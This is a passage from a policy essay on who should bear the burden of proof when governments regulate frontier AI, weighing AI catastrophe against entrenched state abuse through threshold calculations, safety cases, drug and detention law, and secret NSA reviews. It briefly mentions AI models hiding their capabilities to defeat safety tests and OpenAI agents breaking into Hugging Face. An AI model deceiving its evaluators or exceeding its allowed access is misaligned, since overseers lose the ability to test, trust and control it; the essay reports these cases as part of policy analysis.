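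A power over AI might be easier to end than a surveillance power. The people whose messages the agencies collect rarely know about it, and most of them cannot vote in American elections. AI developers would know which of their models the government had blocked, and they have the money to lobby against renewal. That would lower *r*, but it would also make the power more likely to lapse while the danger was real. Congress does sometimes let security powers expire. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) describes Patriot Act powers over wiretaps and business records that Congress created in 2001 and that expired in March 2020.

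The example also favors the temporary power by treating the chance of abuse and the chance of lapsing as independent. A president who has used the power to weaken opponents in Congress is more likely to win the vote on renewing it. Ackerman's escalator, which requires a larger majority for each renewal, is one answer. An AI statute could also end every outstanding order on the day the power expires and require Congress to vote on renewal separately from any other bill. A later Congress could drop the requirement for a separate vote, but its members would have to do so openly.

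## Who should bear the burden of proof

When a temporary power over AI comes up for renewal, the evidence for and against it will probably be thin. With thin evidence, the power lapses if officials have to show that the country still needs it, and continues if opponents have to show that the country doesn't. The burden of proof matters in the same way when a legislature first considers a power, and each time a regulator uses that power to block a model.

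### The parts of a burden of proof

Lawyers distinguish the burden of production from the burden of persuasion. A party with the burden of production must present enough evidence to make the question worth considering, and loses at once if it doesn't. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the judge is still unsure after hearing everything. People usually mean this second burden when they say "burden of proof." The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. In an American civil case, the claimant generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Some cases require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

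A legislature can split the burden of proof, for example by making a developer test a model and hand over the results, but making the regulator persuade a court that the results justify blocking it. Versions of the precautionary principle rarely go into such detail. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, points out that the Rio formula assigns no burden of proof. The Wingspread statement assigns one to whoever proposes an activity, but sets no standard of proof. A still stronger version, which Blackwelder put forward in 2002, would keep an activity on hold until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur." Taken literally, that requires complete certainty, whereas proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires only a little over 99 percent on the estimates Kaivanto cites.

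Some opponents of AI regulation would instead put the burden of proof on the state and set a high standard for meeting it. Castro and McLaughlin, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, draw on Adam Thierer's idea of "permissionless innovation," under which governments should allow new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm.

In both cases the standard decides more than the evidence does. Where it amounts to certainty, whoever bears the burden will lose.

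### A threshold from the costs of error

A legislature can work out a more sensible standard from the costs of its possible mistakes. It might withhold a power that would have prevented a catastrophe, or grant one that officials use to entrench themselves. Let *p* be the chance of an AI catastrophe without the power, *e* the share of that chance the power would remove, and *q* the chance of entrenched abuse that the power would add on balance. Let *A* and *T* be the losses from an AI catastrophe and from entrenched abuse. The power lowers the expected loss from AI by *p* × *e* × *A* and raises the expected loss from abuse by *q* × *T*. It is therefore worth having when

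*p* > (*q* × *T*) / (*e* × *A*).

Like the simpler calculations for two linked risks, this one ignores the small chance that both catastrophes happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that the power would prevent 40 percent of AI catastrophes (*e* = 0.4) and add a 2 percent chance of entrenched abuse (*q* = 0.02). If the two outcomes are equally bad, the threshold is 5 percent. It falls to 2.5 percent if entrenched abuse is half as bad as an AI catastrophe, and rises to 15 percent if it is three times as bad.

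The threshold depends on the ratio of the two losses, not on their absolute size. If both catastrophes turned out to be a thousand times worse than expected, it would stay the same. AI specialists and civil libertarians therefore cannot shift the burden of proof to each other just by showing how terrible extinction or permanent tyranny would be.

Supporters of the power should have to show only that the chance of a catastrophe is probably above the 5 percent threshold. If they had to show that the catastrophe itself was more likely than not, as the ordinary civil standard might suggest, they would lose even if its chance were 40 percent, eight times the threshold.

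If a power does too little good, no evidence about AI can justify it. A power that prevented 1 percent of catastrophes and added a 2 percent chance of abuse would have a threshold of 200 percent, so it would be a mistake even if catastrophe were certain. Everyday harms also raise the threshold. If the power in the earlier example also delayed useful medicines and software, a loss equal to 0.5 percent of *A*, the threshold would rise from 5 to 6.25 percent.

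The calculation should cover each additional power separately. The figures in this table are again invented, the losses are equal, and each row includes the powers in the rows above it.

| Powers | *e* | *q* | Threshold compared with no powers | Threshold compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require incident reports | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 1% | 1% |
| Also block releases | 0.40 | 0.02 | 5% | about 5.6% |
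| Also seize a developer's computers | 0.50 | 0.10 | 20% | 80% |

A legislator who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent should stop at blocking releases, even though an estimate above 20 percent might seem to justify all three powers. The power to seize computers removes only a little more of the AI risk than blocking releases does, and it adds a great deal of danger from officials. A large package is easier to defend as a whole, so its supporters should have to justify each part.

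### Uncertainty about the power itself

Most of the debate about evidence concerns *p*, but the other terms matter just as much. Doubling *q* doubles the threshold, and so does halving *e*. If *q* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 percent and *e* anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold for equal losses could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 25 percent. Even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were known to be exactly 10 percent, it would still be unclear whether that exceeded the threshold.

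The most likely value of *q* can be a poor guide to the threshold. Suppose the power adds a 0.5 percent chance of entrenched abuse if the courts would restrain officials, and a 15.5 percent chance if they would not. If there is a 90 percent chance that the courts would restrain officials, the average added chance is 2 percent. A legislator who considered only the more likely case would set the threshold at 1.25 percent instead of 5 percent, despite usually being right about the courts.

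Estimating *p* and *e* separately can also mislead, because the power may work worst when people need it most. There could be two equally likely situations. In one, the danger is mild (*p* is 2 percent) and the regulator's tests catch most dangerous models (*e* is 0.7). In the other, the danger is severe (*p* is 18 percent) because models hide what they can do, which also defeats most of the tests (*e* is 0.1). The averages are 10 percent and 0.4, so the power seems to clear the 5 percent threshold. But it would remove only 1.4 percentage points of risk in the first situation and 1.8 in the second, less than the 2 points it adds. Evidence that models can deceive their testers therefore weakens the case for a power that relies on tests, even though it strengthens the case for doing something about AI.

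### When to wait and monitor

Once a regulator exists, it needs a standard for individual products. Kaivanto derives one from signal detection theory, a method for drawing conclusions from imperfect tests. A regulator sees a test score, which tends to be higher for harmful products than for harmless ones. The best cut-off is the score at which

(chance of the score if harmful) / (chance of the score if harmless)

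equals the odds that a product is harmless, multiplied by the extra cost of a false alarm and divided by the extra cost of a miss.

If 2 percent of models are dangerous and a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm (both figures are invented), the threshold likelihood ratio for blocking a model is about 0.05. The regulator should then block a model even when its score is nearly 20 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. The threshold is this low because a miss does so much more harm, not because the regulator is prejudiced against developers. If a miss did only ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the regulator would need a score about five times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one.

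When misses are harmful enough, the best cut-off is so low that the regulator should block at almost any score. Waiting for better results is then pointless, and Kaivanto interprets weak precaution as applying in this case. When false alarms are harmful enough, the regulator should let nearly everything through, whatever the test results. In the range between these cases, the decision should depend on the evidence, and Kaivanto recommends a policy of "wait and monitor."

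The width of the middle range depends on how good the test is. Under Kaivanto's formula, the regulator should block practically everything, including about 99.6 percent of harmless products, when the expected loss from false alarms is small enough relative to the expected loss from misses. The expected loss from false alarms depends on how common harmless products are and how much is lost by blocking one. If the test is very weak, with average scores for harmful and harmless products only 0.2 standard deviations apart, this loss has to be below about 57 percent of the expected loss from misses. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, it has to be below about a 1,500th. Better tests therefore leave fewer cases in which the regulator should ignore the results.

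Distrust has the opposite effect. If people think the tests are worthless, the middle range disappears for them, and each group demands whichever blanket policy avoids the mistake it considers worse. Kaivanto thinks this can polarize a society even when nobody treats any value as beyond compromise. AI specialists and civil libertarians could easily become polarized this way if they distrust each other's experts.

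Waiting is safe only if the regulator can limit the harm in the meantime. One way to do this is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under close supervision with a limited number of users, usually for about six months. Financial regulators popularized sandboxes, and the EU's AI Act required every member state to have one for AI by August 2026. Kaivanto thinks they suit particular uses of AI but not the general-purpose models behind them. That seems right for frontier AI. Testing a diagnostic tool in only three hospitals caps the damage it can do, but a thief who copied a general-purpose model during its trial could use it anywhere and for anything.

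Kaivanto's model is also limited when the danger comes from the state. It accounts for countervailing risks by adding them to the harm of blocking a product, which works for harms that blocking causes, such as patients going without a drug. But a power to block AI models creates some danger of entrenched abuse even if the regulator approves every AI model it sees. An analyst would have to add that danger to the harm of every outcome, whether the decision was right or wrong, and it would then cancel out because the cut-off depends only on differences between those harms. A legislature therefore cannot use the method to decide whether to create a licensing agency, though the agency could use it to help set its standard.

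### Justifying a rule without reliable figures

White House guidance called Circular A-4 already requires American agencies to justify major rules by comparing costs and benefits. Agencies' analyses leave out some catastrophes because they are so hard to estimate. When Phillips-Robins wrote in 2022, no public analysis of a federal rule had tried to value protection against hostile AI. The Supreme Court had also allowed agencies to treat some small and uncertain risks as zero. In practice, agencies therefore often gave no weight to dangers that nobody could measure.

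Phillips-Robins wanted agencies to estimate such risks anyway and also to make a convincing case in words. Relying on numbers alone can lead to absurd conclusions. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, on some common assumptions, the expected loss from climate change is infinite if extreme outcomes are likely enough, which would mean spending nearly all of a country's income on prevention. An analyst can avoid this by capping the loss at the value of human survival, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap. Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at no less than $600 trillion. At that figure, a rule that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $600 million, but hardly anyone could check whether the rule had reduced the risk by that much.

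Nobody has put a comparable price on the loss of free government. An agency that assigns a figure to extinction but none to entrenched abuse has in effect set *T* to zero, so any reduction in AI risk will seem to justify any power. Phillips-Robins lists authoritarianism that relies on new technology, alongside AI itself, among the catastrophes that governments should consider. An agency that took this seriously would have to explain, in its analysis of a proposed rule, how officials might misuse it.

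Requiring agencies to make their case in words also guards against exaggeration. An agency's claim that a rule will save ten lives may be believable, but a claim that it will save billions probably reflects an error in the analysis. Phillips-Robins notes that in some statistical models the expected benefit falls as the claimed benefit grows. Such doubt is a good reason to ask for more explanation, though it would be unfair to the few rules that really do prevent an enormous disaster.

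Cost-benefit review normally puts the burden of proof on an agency that wants to act, while an agency that does nothing needs no analysis. Phillips-Robins proposed that agencies report every year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with experts' estimates and proposals for reducing them. Agencies would then have to justify inaction too. However, Circular A-4, the federal guidance on cost-benefit review, covers only formal rules, so an official who telephones a company and asks it to stop a project does not have to show any analysis.

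### Drugs, defendants and detainees

Drug licensing is the usual model for putting the burden on a developer. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Its maker had not tested it for toxicity, and no law required it to. Congress responded in 1938 by making manufacturers submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could go ahead if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within a set period. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required manufacturers to wait for the agency's approval and to show that their drugs worked. The company had to produce evidence under both laws, but after 1962 it could no longer sell a new drug just because the agency had not acted.

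The rule for dietary supplements is the opposite of the rule for drugs. A 1994 law lets companies sell most supplements without FDA approval and makes the government prove that a supplement is unsafe. The FDA proposed limits on ephedra, a stimulant in weight-loss pills, in 1997, but did not ban it until 2004, after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. This example shows that putting the burden of proof on the state can leave a suspected product on sale for years. It does not show which system is better, since slow drug approvals can also lead to deaths.

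The argument for placing the burden of proof on AI developers, as on drug companies, is that they know the product, profit from it and can pay for tests. But drug companies have an accepted way to meet that burden. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, statisticians can be about 95 percent confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. AI developers have no equivalent trial for catastrophes, because they can't release a model thousands of times to measure how often it causes one. They have to argue from tests of what the model can do and how it behaves, and every step from those test results to a conclusion about real-world safety is open to dispute.

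Criminal law puts the burden on the state. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. A standard of 99 percent implies that a wrongful conviction is 99 times as bad. The high standard also reflects distrust of the prosecutor, who has more resources than most defendants and may have political reasons to want a conviction.

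That distrust is relevant when a government wants to close down an AI project, but criminal courts mostly deal with past acts. The confinement of mentally ill people who may be dangerous is a better comparison. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the Supreme Court required the state to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil suit. It did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, partly because psychiatric predictions are too uncertain to meet that standard. Predictions about frontier AI have the same problem. A company that has to postpone a product also loses much less than a person whom the state locks up, so a lower standard is easier to defend for a short delay than for a permanent ban.

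The Supreme Court considered a shifting burden of proof in *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). American allies in Afghanistan had captured Yaser Hamdi, a US citizen, in 2001, and the government held him without charge as an enemy combatant. Its evidence was a short statement by a Defense Department official who had not witnessed the events. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four of the nine justices, concluded that Hamdi was entitled to know the factual basis for his detention and to answer it before a neutral decision-maker. But she allowed the government to rely on secondhand evidence, and once it had presented a credible case, the burden could shift to Hamdi to rebut it with stronger evidence.

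| Decision | Who must first produce evidence | Who loses if doubt remains | How strong the evidence must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, after 1962 | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Adequate tests of safety, controlled studies of benefit |
| Removing a supplement | Government | Government | More likely than not |
| Criminal conviction | Government | Government | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Confining a mentally ill person | Government | Government | Clear and convincing |
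| Detention under O'Connor's opinion | Government | Possibly the detainee | Detainee may have to outweigh a credible case |

O'Connor's approach makes some sense when the detainee knows facts the army does not, such as why he was in Afghanistan. But a prisoner in a naval jail in South Carolina could not easily find witnesses in a war zone. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought the government had to charge Hamdi with a crime or release him unless Congress suspended the right to challenge detention. Nobody tested the shifting burden in Hamdi's case, because the government sent him to Saudi Arabia that October after he agreed to give up his citizenship.

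Before the Iraq war, Saddam Hussein had to prove that he had no weapons of mass destruction. An AI company could face a similar problem if officials blocked its model because of an intelligence report. The company would know much more about the model than the officials did, but it could hardly rebut a claim that foreign spies were about to steal the weights if it could not see the evidence. It would be better off than Saddam only if the law required officials to state a claim that the company could answer.

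### What developers know

International lawyers have argued that whoever holds the evidence should bear the burden of proof. In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a case about French nuclear tests in the Pacific. The court refused, but Judge Christopher Weeramantry wrote in dissent that France should have to show the tests were safe, since it had most of the information. Druzin and colleagues apply his reasoning to AI, arguing that developers should fully understand the threat from a product before they put it on the market.

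A developer would usually meet this burden with a safety case. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes a definition under which the developer identifies hazards, models how they could lead to harm and evaluates its safeguards, to show that the risk stays within limits set by the regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute has sketched one kind of safety case, based on evidence that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. This is fairly easy to check, but it works only while the model lacks that ability. Once the model has it, the developer must show that its safeguards would stop people from using the ability, or that the model would not use it unprompted, and both are much harder to prove.

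*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) favors having governments set the limits and developers show that they meet them. It suggests that this would encourage companies to release models in stages, which makes oversight easier. It acknowledges that safety cases are harder to make for general-purpose models, whose abilities may combine in ways that no single test reveals.

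Developers have begun to accept part of the burden. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results.) It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star," because new abilities make it difficult to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. By November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by its staff and another before release. But OpenAI still judges its own case, so it meets only the burden of production, as a drug company would if it approved its own drugs.

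Developers also don't understand their models as fully as Druzin and colleagues think they should. OpenAI did not expect its agents to break into Hugging Face in July. A developer may learn what a model can do only after training it, when some of the danger is already present. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes rules for a single government-backed project to build very advanced AI. It recommends strict safety cases at each stage but concedes that watertight ones may be impossible before training. It notes that an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy faced the same problem. Anthropic accepted in that policy that proving safety might require research breakthroughs, and it took the policy to imply a pause if capabilities grew faster than the evidence of safety.

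A duty to produce evidence is useful even when the evidence is incomplete. Without one, a company that runs no tests has no problems to disclose, while a careful competitor looks more dangerous because it has found more of them. Outside testers can also check what the company says. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors can see more than outsiders can, but they depend on the company, which could end the arrangement.

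Some critics fear that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation later. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) answers that later rules would still depend on people deciding what the evidence justified, and that society cannot deliberate without evidence. This is a good reply to a company that merely fears stricter rules, but it is less reassuring to someone who fears a hostile government, since officials could use the information to choose which companies to threaten. The law would have to restrict how officials use the information.

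### What states know

The state also has evidence that it may be unwilling to share. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, was alarmed, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. One fear was that China might steal the results.

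VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. A day later, on December 7, The Jerusalem Post published a Reuters report, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, in which two unnamed sources said that all three had. The sources said Google's research had stopped in November, and one said Anthropic had paused in October. The public therefore learned of the requests some weeks after companies had begun acting on them.

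The case for a pause was good because once a company publishes a method for breaking a widely used code, nobody can take it back, and banks and hospitals need time to switch to stronger codes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how such research should proceed. The NSA also had a good reason for secrecy, because an enemy might have learned from a full explanation where to look.

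The NSA did not have to prove anything to anyone outside the government. It made a request and the companies apparently complied, with no court or published standard involved. The agency was also considering requiring researchers to hold security clearances and to give it the first look at important findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. The NSA breaks codes, so it has an obvious reason to want to see a weakness first in order to exploit it, as well as to warn the public.

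VandeHei, who approves of the government's approach to encryption, says the NSA also examines unreleased models more closely than people knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. These decisions are probably the best evidence anywhere of how American officials use a power to stop AI models. They could show how often the reviews catch a real danger (part of *e*) and whether officials treat friends and critics alike (part of *q*). Every rejection may have been wise, but while the decisions stay secret, the government can ask Congress to trust it because of a record that most of Congress may not have seen.

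A court can review the government's reasons for stopping a project while keeping them secret. O'Connor said Hamdi was owed at least a statement of the grounds, a chance to reply and a neutral decision-maker, and a court can provide something close to this in a closed hearing. Since 2015, the court that oversees intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government in some cases. A similar lawyer could test the NSA's reasons for stopping a project without disclosing them to the developer or the public. The government could later publish how many models it had rejected and the general grounds, which would reveal little about any particular weakness.

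### Two burdens

Since developers know most about their models and states know most about their own conduct, a legislature could require each to carry the burden of proof on what it knows best. A developer would have to show that a system is safe enough to release, and the state would have to show that a power over AI is needed and contained. Both requirements follow the Wingspread Statement's principle that whoever proposes an action should bear the burden of proof.

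The developer would have to meet its burden of proof for each model. The law would set a limit in advance on how much risk could remain, and the regulator would specify which test results would satisfy it. That limit cannot be zero, for the same reason that Blackwelder's version of precaution fails. The developer would then submit a safety case that an independent body could check. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would put much of this burden on developers.

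The state would have to meet its burden when a legislature creates or renews a power. To show that the power is needed, its supporters would give reasons to think that *p* and *e* are high enough and that a milder measure would not do nearly as well. To show that it is contained, they would have to produce something like a safety case for the power. They would describe how officials might misuse it, for instance by delaying a license to punish a company for its chatbot's answers, and how a president might use it to stay in office. They would then explain which safeguards would prevent this and what would happen if a safeguard failed. A right to appeal, for example, is worth little to a company that will go bankrupt before the court hears its case.

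The state would still bear a smaller burden of proof each time it used the power. If a developer's safety case met the published standard, officials who wanted to block the model would have to persuade a court that they had found something the standard missed. Without this requirement, officials could satisfy the legislature once with a promise of restraint and then ignore the promise.

Neither side should judge whether it has met its own burden of proof. When creating a power, Congress could decide whether the state had met its burden, and courts could decide disputes about the power's use. This division is imperfect because the president's party may hold the majority in Congress and want the president to have the power. Requiring some support from the opposition, as Ackerman's escalator eventually does, would help, but would also let a minority block a power that the country needed.

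Both burdens also have to include a duty to share evidence, or either side could win by withholding it. Supporters of a power need to know how dangerous the models are, and developers hold most of that information. Developers should have to produce it even though the state has the burden of persuasion on that question. The state should have to produce its record of past reviews, at least to an independent body with the right clearances.

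### When neither side meets its burden

If the state meets its burden of proof and the developer does not, the regulator blocks the model. If the developer succeeds and the state fails, the model goes on sale and the country needs the oversight power less. If both succeed, the model goes on sale and the power stays in reserve. But both may well fail. OpenAI concedes that its safety cases cannot yet match those for aircraft, and no government can show with much confidence how its successors will behave.

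The two burdens stop being symmetrical when both the developer and the state fail to meet them, because only someone with authority over the developer can make it prove anything. If the state fails to justify its power, the legislature does not create that power, and the developer releases a model that nobody has shown to be safe. So unless the law provides otherwise, the result is the same as if the whole burden had been on the state.

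Suppose, with invented figures, that the evidence puts the chance of an AI catastrophe (*p*) between 2 and 12 percent and the chance that the oversight power causes one (*q*) between 0.5 and 4 percent. Suppose also that the power would remove 40 percent of the AI risk (*e* = 0.4) and that the two catastrophes would be equally bad. A developer that must show a risk below 1 percent fails. A state that must show its power is worthwhile even on the least favorable estimates also fails, because the power might remove only 0.8 percentage points of risk and add 4. Yet at the midpoints of both ranges it removes 2.8 points and adds 2.25, so the best guess slightly favors granting it. A strict burden of proof therefore sometimes means acting against the best guess. That can be reasonable if interested parties supplied the guesses, but it means accepting more risk if the guesses are right.

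A legislature can avoid some double failures by asking why the evidence is missing. When a party destroys or withholds evidence, courts may assume the evidence would have hurt its case. A legislature could likewise assume a higher *p* if developers refuse to share test results, and a higher *q* if officials refuse to show even a cleared reviewer how they have used their existing influence. Both would then have a reason to disclose what they know, though this wouldn't help with facts that nobody knows.

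Smaller requests are easier to justify. A developer that cannot show a model is safe for the public may be able to show that it is safe for 50 hospitals, under close monitoring and without access to the weights. Likewise, a government may be able to show that an order is contained if it stops one named model for 90 days and lapses unless a court extends it, even if the government cannot show this for a general licensing power. Kaivanto's middle range suggests a similar compromise, since both measures limit the damage while people learn more.

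They work less well if the danger arises during training, before there is a release to restrict. The developer may be unable to make its case without first building the model, and a 90-day order may expire before the evidence improves. Refusing the state a formal power may also leave its informal influence in place. The NSA did not have to meet any burden of proof in public for its requests, nor did the administration for its unpublished reviews.

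## Whether a default in favour of one side can be defended

When neither the developer nor the state can meet its burden of proof, the law still needs a rule for deciding the outcome. One solution is an asymmetric default, a presumption that favors one side until the other meets its burden of proof. An AI specialist would want the presumption to favor oversight powers, and a civil libertarian would want it to favor restraint. Both can argue their case without a precise estimate of either risk.

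### Whether tyranny is the lesser evil

People who favor oversight can argue that extinction is worse than tyranny because tyranny may end. If a country trusts its officials too much, its citizens or their grandchildren may still correct the mistake, but nobody can correct a mistake that has killed everyone.

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason for treating extinction as a special case. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. He guessed that most people see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater because, according to The New York Review of Books, killing the last 1 percent would destroy humanity's entire future.

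Parfit's reasoning also applies to tyranny if the tyranny is permanent. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied under Parfit, uses "existential catastrophe" for anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice* (Ord 2020), this covers extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilization survives in a terrible form. By that standard, an AI disaster that killed 99 percent of people and left the rest free to rebuild would be less bad than a permanent tyranny. According to the EA Forum, Ord's category includes dystopias that most of their inhabitants want. Officials who could decide what chatbots tell the public might create such a dystopia, since people who know of no alternative have little reason to rebel.

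The argument therefore depends on why tyrannies end. The economist Bryan Caplan examined this in "The Totalitarian Threat," a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008). Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, so popular revolt brought down none of the three dictators. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. It softened later, under leaders such as Khrushchev, Gorbachev and Deng, who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Caplan thought such leaders lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the world to keep its future leaders loyal, but it would then fall behind its rivals.

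Both weaknesses could be temporary. A world government would have no rivals, and new technology could solve the problem of succession. Caplan thought better surveillance of the public would add little, because these regimes already controlled open dissent. He worried more about tools that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely or expose secret doubters inside the ruling party. He had brain scans and genetic screening in mind for finding doubters, but an AI system that read every official's messages might also find them.

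Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not fall and 25 percent if only one remains. He acknowledged that these are guesses, and wrote on the blog Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. But the large gap between the last two estimates reflects his main argument, that the risk is much greater under a single world government. A national regulator with free countries around it is much less likely to contribute to permanent tyranny than a single world authority over AI.

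The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, had suggested in a 2006 article that one country might use a breakthrough in a technology such as AI to subjugate the others. Caplan thought it highly implausible that any country could keep a monopoly long enough to do so. His view is less reassuring if governments use their oversight powers to stop anyone else from catching up.

The evidence needed to justify an oversight power depends partly on how often tyranny lasts. In the earlier illustration, supporters of the power had to show at least a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe if entrenched abuse was equally bad. Suppose that extinction and permanent tyranny each count as a loss of 100, a tyranny that ends after some decades counts as 10, and every AI catastrophe means extinction. If one entrenched regime in ten is permanent, the average loss from entrenched abuse is 19 and the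 threshold falls to about 1 percent. If half are permanent, the threshold is 2.75 percent. Caplan thought an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. If permanent tyranny is twice as bad as extinction and half of entrenched regimes are permanent, the threshold is back above 5 percent. The hope that tyranny will end can therefore lower the standard of proof for an oversight power, but its supporters still need evidence that an AI catastrophe is likely enough to meet that standard.

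### Whether AI will outrun correction

Another argument for favoring oversight is that AI may advance faster than a government can respond. *Radical Optionality* argues that the institutions needed to govern very powerful AI will take years to build, so work on them must start before such AI exists. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. If that continues, the time between a warning and a disaster will keep shrinking.

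A civil libertarian can reply that speed makes officials more dangerous too. A president with very capable AI might disable opponents before a court could schedule a hearing. Governments can also prepare without gaining the power to block anything.

An expert with no authority cannot stop a dangerous release, so preparation is not enough if there will be no time to pass a law. The lack of time is a good reason to settle the terms of an emergency power early, including its limits, but it does not justify a broad power. It also makes slow safeguards, such as an appeal that takes two years, almost useless.

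### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019) makes a more general argument for strong government. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions are useful or a mixed blessing, but a black ball is one that would by default destroy the civilization that drew it. He hypothesizes that technology will at some point make such devastation extremely likely unless societies can police individuals and coordinate states far better than they do now.

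In one of Bostrom's scenarios, anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, there would be about 8,000 such people in the world. Governments could not deter them or take the materials out of circulation, so they would have to catch every plotter in advance. In other scenarios the danger comes from states, for instance when whoever strikes first is sure to win. Policing citizens would not help there, and Bostrom thinks only effective global governance would.

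Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon," in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that, at $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world output. He also expects that, after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, whereas Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person.

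Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone else. He also acknowledges that a world government would be a "single point of failure," because a harmful ideology that captured it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. He says almost nothing more about these dangers, on the grounds that they are well known, and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. His conclusion falls well short of a default in favor of oversight, because he claims only that the hypothesis gives societies an additional reason to develop these capacities, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true.

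Critics have also questioned the hypothesis itself. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that dangerous technologies have a range of antidotes, so universal surveillance is not the only protection. Bostrom answers that specific remedies fail against some black-ball technologies, particularly those that need only common materials.

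Training the most capable AI models still takes enormous computing clusters that few organizations can afford, so a government can inspect those organizations without watching everyone else. If a dangerous model's weights spread, however, the police would have to look for misuse on ordinary computers. A civil libertarian who fears mass surveillance therefore has some reason to support narrow checks before release. That reason is weaker if other developers soon publish equally capable models, since the checks would then delay the spread of dangerous models by only a few months.

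### The long record of abusive governments

Supporters of restraint can point out that governments have abused power throughout history, whereas AI has never caused a catastrophe. Abuse is also common today. Just over a quarter of humanity lives in electoral or liberal democracies, down from almost half in 2016, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Twice as many countries are moving toward autocracy as toward democracy.

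The lack of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low, because chatbots came into wide use only in late 2022. If the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year, four years without one would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an annual chance as high as 53 percent. The real chance is surely lower, but the record is too short to show that. It is also little evidence about future models, and it could never include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

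Narayanan and Kapoor make a better version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI "speculative" because nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero, whereas nuclear war is plainly possible. But they also expect research to reduce the uncertainty, as it did when astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 and later observations settled the question. That is a reason to gather more evidence about AI. Tests of AI models and reports of incidents are the closest equivalent to those observations, and a government may need some oversight powers to get them.

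The historical record also supports the other side on one point, since tyrannies have been common but most have ended. Someone who cites history to show that officials will probably abuse a power has to explain why AI would make the abuse last longer than usual.

### Contested beliefs and the state's right to coerce

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of contested beliefs. If this principle is sound, it creates a presumption against licensing. They see an important difference between requiring a license to develop a model and paying for research on defenses, because a license compels people who may reject the reasons for it. They think a government that cannot justify compulsion to such people loses some of its legitimacy. In their experience, many scholars opposed California's SB 1047 on these grounds rather than out of self-interest.

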